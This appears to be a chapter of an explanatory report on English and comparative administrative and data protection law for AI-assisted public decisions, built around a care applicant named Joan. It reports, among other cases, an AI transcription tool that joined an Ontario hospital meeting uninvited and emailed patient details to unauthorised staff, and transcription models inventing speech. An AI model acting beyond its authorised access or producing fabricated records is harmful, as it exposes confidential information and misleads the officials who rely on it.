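In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a computer template. The system generated a letter and sent it from another site. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Celantano had not read the letter, and later testified that the words about interest shouldn't have been there. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then refused to cancel the rest of the interest and told him it had sent the letter in error.

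As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and so could not decide again. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Justices Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that he had read the letter in its natural sense, but held that a decision to cancel interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

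Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter with evidence of what the official had privately meant. Kerr also thought that the law's idea of a decision had to take account of machines that now do some or all of the deciding, and doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The institute's commentator found the question of whether there had been a decision interesting but of no practical help in running a tax system.

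The ruling doesn't bind English courts, but the problem could easily arise in Joan's case. If a language model drafted her letter and wrote "seven mornings" when the officer had approved three, it seems that under the majority's test the council would never have granted seven. Under Kerr's approach, the letter would count as a decision until someone lawfully corrected it, which seems fairer to a daughter who has stopped driving over at weekends. Kerr's doubt that such cases would be rare also looks stronger now, because a language model can produce a new error in any letter. Staff can find and remove an error in a template because it is the same every time.

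Under the majority's test, a decision needs a mental process, so a refusal that software issues by itself may not be a decision either, unless a statute makes it one. Some statutes do, and Kerr cites the Australian law on registering business names, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's. The majority described their test as a general one that might not suit every issue, so a later court could depart from it. They also refused to let Pintarich add arguments based on contract and estoppel (a rule that can hold someone to a promise another person has relied on) because he raised them too late. A taxpayer who raised them in time might do better.

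### Discretion and rigid rules

An official who has discretion must not "fetter" it, which means applying a policy so strictly that no case could be an exception. A policy is lawful as long as the authority doesn't refuse to listen to reasons for an exception. Joan's council may therefore start from a guideline of three mornings for anyone who can wash at a sink, but the officer must be willing to hear why Joan's case is different.

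A guideline built into software must also leave room for exceptions. If the menu in the case system offers no more than three mornings, the council has fettered its discretion, whatever its written policy says about exceptions. It may also have done so if anything above the tool's suggestion needs a manager's approval and no manager ever gives it. Sales thinks the rule against fettering may sometimes make it unlawful to use an automated system without oversight by the person who holds the power, and that AI might have to be limited to supporting work, such as flagging possible problems for an official to examine.

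His reasoning assumes that automated systems apply rigid criteria or a single statistical model to everyone. That is truer of fixed rules and scores than of language models, which are more flexible. But even a flexible model wouldn't fix a system in which nobody with authority was willing to depart from its answer.

Sales acknowledges that consistency also has legal weight. The Supreme Court has held that people are sometimes entitled to have their applications decided under a published policy. An officer therefore needs a good reason to give Joan less than the guideline, just as an officer who never gives anybody more needs one. Sales also quotes an older judgment in which the court warned authorities not to "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

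Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, argues that the law already permits AI in some discretionary decisions. Spanish, EU and US rules don't prohibit it, and Covilla thinks AI suits discretion that depends on correlations and predictions, such as choosing which fruit sellers to inspect. An inspector also has discretion in judging whether a seller's fruit counts as rotten, and in choosing whether to close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the case. Covilla would allow AI to contribute to both decisions, with conditions on the care officials take, the reasons they give and how courts review the result.

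Germany is the exception in this comparison. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, a public body can fully automate a measure only if a statute authorises this and the measure involves no discretion or margin of assessment. A German agency could automate Joan's savings test but not the decision on the number of mornings. Covilla reports criticism that the rule is too blunt, because software might help analyse complicated facts during the investigation.

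Covilla's argument depends heavily on the absence of legal prohibitions. For example, the Spanish law on automated administrative action doesn't mention discretion, and Covilla infers that officials may automate it. The US part of the comparison relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In England, the absence of a prohibition isn't enough, because a council needs a legal power to act and must use it without fettering its discretion. But these duties don't stop Joan's officer from looking at a forecast of her risk of falling and then deciding what to do about it.

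### Adequate inquiries

The duty to make adequate inquiries is called the Tameside duty, after a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, which the House of Lords decided in 1976 (reported in 1977). The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to all. After an election, the new council reversed that decision. It then had to select pupils before the autumn, and teachers were threatening not to help. The Secretary of State for Education thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

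The minister lost. Lord Diplock asked whether he had put the right question to himself and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it (Samiul Huq, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, 2026). The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Later courts have applied the duty cautiously. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. But the Court of Appeal reaffirmed in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider the discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee,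 2026) discusses a ruling that suggests the duty is also heavier in some decisions to detain migrants.

The officer has to decide what Joan needs to achieve outcomes such as keeping clean, using a summary that may omit the laundry in the bath. That omission alone probably wouldn't make the decision unlawful, since a court doesn't intervene merely because another phone call would have been sensible. Her case would be stronger if the summary recorded that she "manages washing" while the hospital letter described her fear of the bath, and the officer had both but opened only one.

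### Reasons

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but a statute may require them, and courts sometimes require them as a matter of fairness. In *Doody* (1993), a case about the minimum time life prisoners must serve, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working".

Under the Care Act 2014 the council must give Joan a written record of its decision on eligibility, with reasons. It may also have to explain the amount of care it offers. In *Savva* (2010), decided under earlier legislation, the Court of Appeal let Kensington and Chelsea use a points-based formula as a starting point for a disabled woman's care budget, but required the council to explain how it had reached the final sum. The explanation could be short, such as a list of the services she needed, the time allowed for each and the hourly cost.

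A language model could write Joan a persuasive paragraph about why three mornings are enough, but the paragraph might include none of the officer's reasoning. Courts are wary of reasons produced after a challenge, because even an honest official may tailor them to the complaint. They sometimes accept later explanations, and Sales suggests that they might do so more readily for automated systems, which often can't give reasons immediately, while closely scrutinising cases where the accountable official can't explain the result.

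This concession makes more sense for fixed rules, which an expert can trace, than for language models, whose later explanations are only more generated text. In Joan's case, the officer could avoid this problem by writing two or three lines of reasons before a model drafts the letter.

### Statutes on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Decisions covered by Article 22 are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.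 Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, including health information.

A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it at the end. European data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token review. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who uses the score "draws strongly" on it.

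The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that the Dutch regulator fined the ride-hailing company just under 825 million euros in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. Complaints from 171 French drivers started the case. The regulator says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

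*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding against Uber to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disagrees, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the regulators are right about the facts, the case was an easy one and doesn't settle how much a reviewer has to do. The Dutch regulator argued in a 2025 draft, according to the trade news site PPC Land, that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it.

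The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU rule. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions by automated means, with safeguards. These articles apply when no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. The person affected is entitled to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest it. Decisions that use sensitive data are still more tightly restricted, which matters for Joan because nearly everything in her file concerns her health.

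Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the system before anyone uses it. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. Suppliers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, so an agency has to check which date applies before it relies on Article 14.

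Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an instruction to federal departments, not an Act of Parliament. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. Before using a system, departments must rate its likely impact on a four-level scale. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

California's SB 947, which the state legislature passed in August 2026 and sent to the governor, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If signed, the bill would take effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) explains that if an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to examine the case and corroborate the outcome, and workers could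 ask to see the data behind it. "Corroborate" suggests that the reviewer needs some support for the decision beyond the system's output, though employers and courts would have to work out how much.

Australia's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 is a private member's bill, which means the government didn't introduce it. It imposes no duties unless Parliament passes it.

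| Rule | Trigger | What the human must be able to do | Does it cover AI advice to a human decider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Intervene, hear the person's view and reconsider | Only if the human's part is a token one, or the decider draws strongly on a score |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene, consider representations and deal with a challenge | No, if the involvement is meaningful |
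| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system | Understand, disregard, reverse or stop it | Yes, though some tools for preparatory tasks fall outside the high-risk class |
| Canada's directive | A federal system that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Yes |
| California's SB 947, as the legislature passed it | Sole or primary reliance on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker | Review and corroborate the decision | Yes, if the system was the primary evaluator |

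### AI advice to a human decider

Under the UK rule, if software alone had set Joan's mornings, Article 22C would entitle her to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the result, in addition to the limits on using her health data. Because an officer reads the papers and can change the result, Article 22C gives her none of these rights, even if a tool's summary or suggestion largely determined what the officer thought. Samiul Huq points out this gap and uses the legal scholar Oliver Butler's term "augmented decision-making" for systems that assist an official without replacing them.

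The line is sensible because an official who really considers the case already provides much of what the safeguards are meant to secure, and a council could hardly run if even using a spell-checker triggered a right to contest. But the line depends on the quality of the officer's involvement, which is hard to see from outside. SCHUFA makes the line less sharp in the EU, because a score can count as the decision even when somebody else takes the last step. British courts may consider that ruling but don't have to follow it. It also concerned a credit score, which is a different sort of output from a summary of Joan's file.

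In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused". Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, has chosen automated decisions in the public sector as one of its new projects.

Samiul Huq uses *Tameside* to argue that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool. A council would have little to investigate if it used AI only to correct the spelling in Joan's letter, but if its officers decided from AI summaries, it would need to know whether the tool tends to leave things out of care files. It could find out by testing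 the tool on old cases. It would make sense for the council to do this once for all its officers, since individual officers lack the time and access.

Sales similarly suggests that courts could use "a Tameside-style duty" to make an authority examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses. The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the principle to councils, warning that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are. These are arguments about how the law should develop, and none of them cites a case in which a court quashed a decision because officials failed to investigate an AI tool.

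Lawyers who agree about the duty disagree about how strictly judges should enforce it. Paul Craig, whose textbook Samiul Huq discusses, doubts that the usual test of unreasonableness is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a tool becomes central to a rational decision once officials depend on it. Judges could adopt his approach immediately, since it doesn't change the threshold. But under *Plantagenet Alliance* the authority largely decides how far to inquire, so a council might argue that a supplier's test results were enough. Craig's approach would give Joan a better chance of defeating that argument.

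She would also have to find out that a tool had played a part. A claim for judicial review must normally start promptly and within three months. Sales accepts that three months may be too short to build a case about an opaque system, and thinks courts should be more willing to extend the deadline and public bodies should explain how such systems work before a claim begins.

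## Protecting confidential information before a tool is used

Before any tool can help with Joan's application, somebody has to give it information about her. Her file covers her health, her savings, how she washes and how she gets on with her family. Four separate legal protections restrict who may see such information. People often call all four "confidentiality", so a manager may assume that a supplier who satisfies one has satisfied them all.

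### Four duties

Data protection law covers information about any identifiable living person. The council must have a lawful reason to use Joan's information, explain that use to her, collect no more than it needs, and keep the information accurate and secure. These duties fall on the council as an organisation, and a regulator enforces them. Joan can't waive them, because her agreement to an insecure tool wouldn't make the tool secure.

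The duty of professional confidence is older and more personal than data protection law. A social worker who learns something in confidence must not pass it on without good reason. Telling a friend at a bus stop that Joan is afraid of her bath breaks this duty, even if nobody wrote down her fear. Joan can release the social worker from the duty by agreeing to the disclosure. The duty may continue after her death, when data protection law no longer applies.

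Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and some documents prepared for litigation. It is the client's right rather than a duty, but the client's lawyers have a duty to protect it. The client may be Joan or, if she challenges the decision, the council. An English court can't order a client to reveal privileged advice just because the advice would be useful, although it can order a social worker to reveal a confidence when justice requires it.

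In the United Kingdom, the Official Secrets Act 1989 protects certain information about security, defence, international relations and crime under criminal law. It applies mainly to Crown servants and government contractors, and a council social worker is usually neither. But council staff can come within the Act if a police officer gives them intelligence in confidence, perhaps about a gang that targets older people. Joan's consent would make no difference, because the information isn't hers to release.

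### One interview, from the kitchen to the courtroom

Suppose the social worker uses a transcription tool on a phone to record a forty-minute conversation with Joan at her kitchen table. Her daughter joins in, and Joan mentions a neighbour who does her shopping. The tool has already collected information about three people, only one of whom asked for help. If nobody told Joan and her daughter about the recording, the council has probably broken data protection law, even if the recording is secure.

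Bussewitz (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* that many notetakers also create a "voiceprint", an acoustic signature for each speaker, to tell speakers apart. Some banks use voiceprints to verify customers by phone, so a stolen one could help a fraudster. Illinois law requires written notice and informed consent before anyone collects voiceprints, but a lawyer told Bussewitz that most companies using notetakers have no system for giving notice and obtaining consent.

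Sometimes a meeting is recorded without anyone deciding to record it. In September 2024 doctors at an Ontario hospital held an online meeting about their liver patients, and the transcription tool Otter.ai recorded it. According to Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, a doctor who had left the hospital in 2023 was still on the invitation list under a personal email address. More than a year after leaving, the doctor installed Otter.ai and gave it access to a digital calendar, where it could find meetings and join them. Hannay (2025), in *AI bot recorded doctors' meeting, sent patient info*, reports that the tool then sent details about the patients to dozens of current and former staff, some of whom had no right to them. The hospital reported the breach that December (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital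 privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, 2025). An up-to-date invitation list would have kept the tool out, but a list of approved tools would not have, because the hospital had never approved Otter.ai.

The phone then sends the audio to a server, perhaps in another country. Encryption stops eavesdroppers on the way, but it doesn't restrict what the recipient does with it. Data protection law has rules on security and on sending personal information abroad, and a careless transfer can break both. If the police officer's intelligence came up in the conversation, sending it to a supplier with no authority to receive it could itself be an offence.

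Storing information may leave copies on the phone, with the supplier, in a backup and in the council's case system. Each copy can be kept for longer than it is needed, which is a data protection problem. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, uses a tool called Abridge to record appointments, including mental health sessions. A spokesperson told American Community Media, whose reporting appears in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), that Kaiser keeps recordings for no longer than 14 days. But a clinician's note based on the recording stays in the patient's file after that. Another lawyer interviewed by Bussewitz warned that suppliers can also keep a meeting's metadata, such as its time and participants, after they delete its content.

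The supplier's own staff may then be able to open the recording. Most people would probably accept that a council uses outside companies to store its files. Giving Joan's interview to a supplier that has promised to keep it secret therefore need not break professional confidence, though an engineer who read her transcript out of curiosity would break it. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, explains in the Markup article that contracts between health systems and suppliers vary widely on how long suppliers keep data, whether they may share it with other clients, and what happens to it when the contract ends.

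Contracts also vary on whether a supplier may train its models on recordings. Joan spoke to the social worker to get help with washing. Improving a commercial product is a different purpose and would need its own justification under data protection law. Training also makes deletion much harder, because a model can sometimes memorise and reproduce its training data. Kaiser insists that it doesn't use its data for training.

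The council's own staff are the next risk. Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Bussewitz that text is much easier to search and cheaper to store than video. Any colleague with access to a transcript can find "bath" or "bank card" in a second, while a recording would take an afternoon to play. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) illustrates the danger, although it did not involve AI. A doctor with legitimate access to several hospitals' shared records searched them for newborn boys, then contacted the parents to offer circumcisions at a private clinic. The system's security against outsiders did not prevent this breach of confidence.

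If Joan sues, the court can order the council to disclose relevant documents, which may include a full transcript. Complying with such an order doesn't normally break data protection law or professional confidence. The supplier may receive an order too. Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, reports that a California federal judge has ordered publication of the chat logs of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, had fought to keep them secret. The case is very different from home care, but it shows that a supplier's promise of secrecy doesn't bind a judge. Legal privilege is designed to protect documents at this stage, but it is easy to lose before then.

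### The Heppner ruling on privilege

A grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, an American company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after learning he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't suggested it. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had ruled.

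In February, Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read the documents. Bussewitz writes that the judge ordered Heppner to provide them, but the government had already obtained them under a search warrant.

Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting the claim of attorney-client privilege. The first was that Claude isn't a lawyer, which in his view settled the claim by itself. The second was that the exchanges weren't confidential, because the privacy policy then in force allowed Anthropic to train Claude on what users typed and to disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. The third was that Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude. Rakoff thought this point was closer, because Heppner's lawyers said he had made the documents in order to talk to them. But they hadn't directed him to do so, and giving them the documents afterwards didn't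 make the documents privileged. Even information that Heppner had received from his lawyers lost its protection when he typed it into Claude.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, an American rule that protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. No lawyer had prepared or requested these documents, and they didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy at the time.

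The ruling leaves much open because it comes from a single trial judge and concerns a public service with particular terms. A contract that promised secrecy would weaken the second reason but not the first, so a more expensive subscription might not have helped Heppner. Instructions from his lawyers to use Claude might have helped, because Rakoff accepted that Claude might then arguably have counted as their agent, as an expert they hired could. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business services that let people who aren't lawyers ask legal questions.

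Other American judges have been more protective of people who represent themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) lists two such cases. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan on the day Rakoff announced the Heppner ruling from the bench, the court refused to make a woman hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. It treated the material as her protected work product, and held that she would lose the protection only if she disclosed the material to her opponent or in a way likely to reach her opponent. A Colorado court took a similar approach in *Morgan v. V2X* in March, though it made the plaintiff name the tool. These plaintiffs had no lawyer whose thinking the rule could protect, which may explain part of the difference. But the judges also disagree about whether typing information into a chatbot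 amounts to telling a third party.

English courts don't have to follow any of these rulings. The nearest English authority is the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which arose because immigration advisers had cited cases that don't exist. One adviser admitted pasting draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploading Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. The tribunal said that putting such letters into an "open source" tool like ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. It contrasted such tools with "closed" ones such as Microsoft Copilot.

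According to Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution*, no English court or tribunal had commented directly on this question before, and nobody had asked the tribunal to rule on it. Fields, a barrister, responds in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed* that lawyers should read the remark in the light of what happens to an uploaded document. This seems right. ChatGPT isn't open source in the usual sense of software whose code anyone can inspect, and giving a letter to a company is different from publishing it on the web, although it can still be a serious breach of confidence. Until a higher court decides the point, though, a council officer would be unwise to paste a solicitor's advice about Joan's appeal into a public chatbot, since her lawyers could argue that the council had given up its right to withhold the advice.

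### Staff who paste case files into chatbots

In the best-documented case, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT in 2023 to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) found that the report described a doll, which the father had used for sexual purposes, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care. A manager had signed off the report. A departmental lawyer noticed the strange language about a week later, and the department replaced the report. The error didn't change any decision about the child.

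The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering names. The regulator concluded that the worker probably had entered them, partly because colleagues described seeing it done. Nobody could check, because the department's logs recorded visits to the ChatGPT website but not what staff typed there. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the site in six months. The department emailed them to ask what they used such tools for, and ten replied.

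The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT use in the documents for 100 of them. Its use in these cases was only suspected, because the reviewers often couldn't tell a chatbot's prose from a person's poor work, and sometimes disagreed with one another. The department maintained that the court report was an isolated incident, but nine of the suspect cases that the regulator examined suggested it was not, although none was as harmful.

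At the time, the department had general policies on privacy and technology but no specific rules on chatbots. It issued guidance in October 2023, but the regulator thought the content, though broadly adequate, was not enough for child protection. The regulator ordered the department to block 15 named tools for child protection staff, watch for new ones, and keep the blocks in place until 5 November 2026.

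A second Australian case involved far more people. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about a housing programme for flood victims to ChatGPT. The authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* reports that the spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and included information about 2,031 people, such as names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. The public learned of the breach only in October, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025). The authority has found no evidence that any of the data is publicly available and believes the risk of misuse is low, but this is its own assessment, not a regulator's. Even if the authority is right, the people in the spreadsheet lost any say over who held their details, and most had no way of knowing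 for more than six months.

Neither case involved a hacker, and the Victorian worker said they wanted to save time and produce work that looked more professional. A council that bans public chatbots without giving staff another way to get through their paperwork should expect some of them to keep using chatbots in secret.

### What the controls leave uncovered

| Control | What it helps prevent | What it leaves uncovered |
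|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | A supplier using case data for its own purposes, if the contract forbids it | Staff who use something else, and visitors who bring their own tools |
| Local hosting | Files leaving the organisation | Curious colleagues, court orders and weak security at the council itself |
| Redaction | Exposure of names and addresses | Details that identify somebody without a name |
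| Access limits | Searches by staff who have no role in the case | Misuse by staff who do have permission |
| Short retention | A growing store of old recordings | Copies made before deletion |
| No recording | The creation of a transcript | Written notes, and devices that nobody has noticed |

An approved tool can satisfy one regulator and not another. The English tribunal recommended Microsoft Copilot as a way to summarise documents without disclosing them. The Victorian regulator ordered the department to stop child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot because it was worried about leaks and also about inaccurate reports, a risk the department agreed even a secure internal tool carried. The regulator based its ban on the tools' limitations in 2024 and accepted that better models might change the position. Models have since become much better at understanding context, so inaccuracy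 is now a weaker reason for the ban. Confidentiality is still at risk if a worker sends a family's details to a company that has no agreement with the department.

Local hosting deals with that problem more directly, which is why Moon and colleagues kept their Canadian child welfare notes on a local computer. But someone still has to maintain the computer, and a council's own security may be worse than a large supplier's. Local hosting also doesn't protect against someone who is already inside the system, as the doctor in Ontario was.

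Redacting names protects people's identities less than it seems to. The Victorian regulator stressed that information without names is still personal if someone could reasonably work out whom it describes. Joan's neighbours would recognise her from a description of an 83-year-old who fell in her kitchen in March and whose daughter drives two hours to see her every weekend. Removing those details too would leave the tool with little to summarise. Redaction can also reduce accuracy. When Moon and colleagues replaced names with general labels, the model mixed up which parent had done what.

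Access limits work best when they restrict bulk copying as well as reading. After the flood recovery breach, the New South Wales authority limited manual downloads from its main systems, which would make it harder for a temporary worker to move 12,000 rows out of them. Caseworkers still need to open the cases on their own lists, and software can't easily distinguish a legitimate search from one made out of curiosity. Logging searches and asking staff to explain unusual ones would help, but this detects misuse only after it has happened.

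Deleting the recording quickly protects Joan from leaks but may destroy evidence she needs. If the summary records that she "manages washing" but she remembers describing her fear of the bath, the recording would show what she said, but it may be gone after 14 days. The council could let her ask for a copy before it deletes the recording, or suspend deletion when she appeals. It must in any case stop deleting relevant material once it expects litigation.

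The only way to prevent a transcript from existing is not to record, but this can apply to just part of a meeting. Bussewitz interviewed Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer who won't discuss anything of substance until the notetaker is off. Bussewitz also suggests letting it run for the routine part of a meeting and stopping it before the delicate part. Joan's social worker could record the questions about meals and medicines and then put the phone away. This takes some judgement, because people sometimes make their most private remarks earlier in a meeting.

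### Questions that secure hosting does not settle

A council could be wrong to record a conversation even if it stores the recording securely. Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* explains that before these tools, a therapist might write only a few sentences about a session. Most of what a patient said was therefore never on record. The Markup quotes a Kaiser social worker whose patients with HIV often don't want even the diagnosis in their chart. Another Kaiser social worker, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, believes that recording a therapy session changes how the patient behaves. This is the opinion of a union representative who opposes the tool, not a measured effect, but Joan, who already says she manages, might plausibly say so more firmly if a phone were recording her. The next section includes carers' views on privacy from a note-taking experiment.

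Refusing is also hard. Kaiser requires clinicians to ask permission, but several told American Community Media that the consent process doesn't explain where recordings go or who can hear them, and that managers wouldn't say when asked. Marcucci-Morris described patients hearing that the tool would give their doctor more time at home with family, which makes refusal feel unkind. Ligia Pacheco, a social worker who was a patient at Kaiser, refused, noticed the doctor's discomfort and later changed doctors. Joan has even more reason to agree, since she may suspect that refusing will delay her carer.

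Owens, interviewed by Michigan Public (2026), cites a wide body of research showing that a signed consent form doesn't on its own mean that someone has made an informed choice. Owens thinks anyone who records a conversation should first talk to the other person about it. Illinois, Maine and Colorado ban the use of AI to record or transcribe therapy sessions without consent, and patients in California are suing two health providers over Abridge recordings that they say they never agreed to, according to Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026). No court has yet ruled on their claims.

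An English council usually relies on its public duties, rather than consent, as its lawful basis for handling personal information. It might therefore be able to record Joan without her agreement, as long as it told her. It would still be better to ask her, and to make refusal easy by offering the same appointment with handwritten notes. Before the council uses the tool, the social worker should be able to explain in a sentence or two who will hear the recording and when it will be deleted.

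The daughter also needs to know about the recording because her voice is on it, but that doesn't entitle her to the transcript. She may already know about the fall and the bath, but Joan might have told the social worker about a lump that she has mentioned to no one else. A tool that emails its summary to everyone at a meeting, as the one in Ontario did, would send the daughter this information before anyone had considered whether she should have it.

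The hardest case is when keeping a confidence could be dangerous. Suppose Joan tells her social worker that the neighbour who does her shopping has kept her bank card and that money is missing, then says the social worker mustn't tell anyone. Under the Care Act, the council must make enquiries if it reasonably suspects that an adult with care needs is suffering financial or other abuse and can't protect herself because of those needs. The social worker has to judge whether Joan is confused about the card, whether she is afraid of the neighbour, and whether acting against her wishes would stop her from confiding in anyone again. A tool could flag the remark for attention, but it should not alert the police or Joan's daughter on its own.

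English law lets a professional break a confidence for the sake of safety, but only as far as safety requires. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a man who had killed five people was being held in a secure hospital, and his solicitors commissioned a psychiatrist's report to support his discharge. The psychiatrist thought he was still dangerous. When the solicitors didn't use the report, the psychiatrist sent it to the hospital against the patient's wishes, and the Court of Appeal held that this was justified. Selling the same report to a newspaper would have been unlawful. If the social worker decides to act, the council's safeguarding team needs to hear only about the card and the missing money, not the other thirty-eight minutes.

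## Recording and transcribing interviews and meetings

Once Joan has agreed to be recorded, the social worker puts a phone on the kitchen table and starts the interview. A transcription tool turns the forty-minute recording into a completed form in four steps: it recognises the words, separates the speakers, summarises what they said and fills in a template. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake can reach the form unless somebody notices it.

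### From sound to a completed form

Speech recognition software cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the strength of the sound at different pitches, and searches for the words that best account for the measurements. The classic method picks the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

Here A is the audio. The first term is the probability of that audio if someone spoke those words, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. Newer tools use one large network instead of calculating the terms separately, but it still combines evidence from the sound with patterns learned from text.

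When Joan speaks towards the phone, the recording leaves little doubt about what she said. If the kettle is boiling, several sentences may fit the sound about equally well, and the software tends to produce the one people say most often. "I haven't fallen since March" and "I have fallen since March" differ by one weak syllable, and a fluent transcript doesn't show that the syllable was unclear.

According to *Automated medical scribe*, an encyclopedia article about AI transcription tools in medicine, the models mix transcribing with predicting the next words, and are especially likely to turn short silences or background noises into invented speech. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) quotes Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, who argues that some tools have "integrated a hallucination risk as a design choice". Predicting words also helps the tools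 handle poor recordings, so suppliers have a reason to keep it. Suppliers could instead have the tools mark unclear passages as inaudible, as a careful typist would, but staff would then have more gaps to fill.

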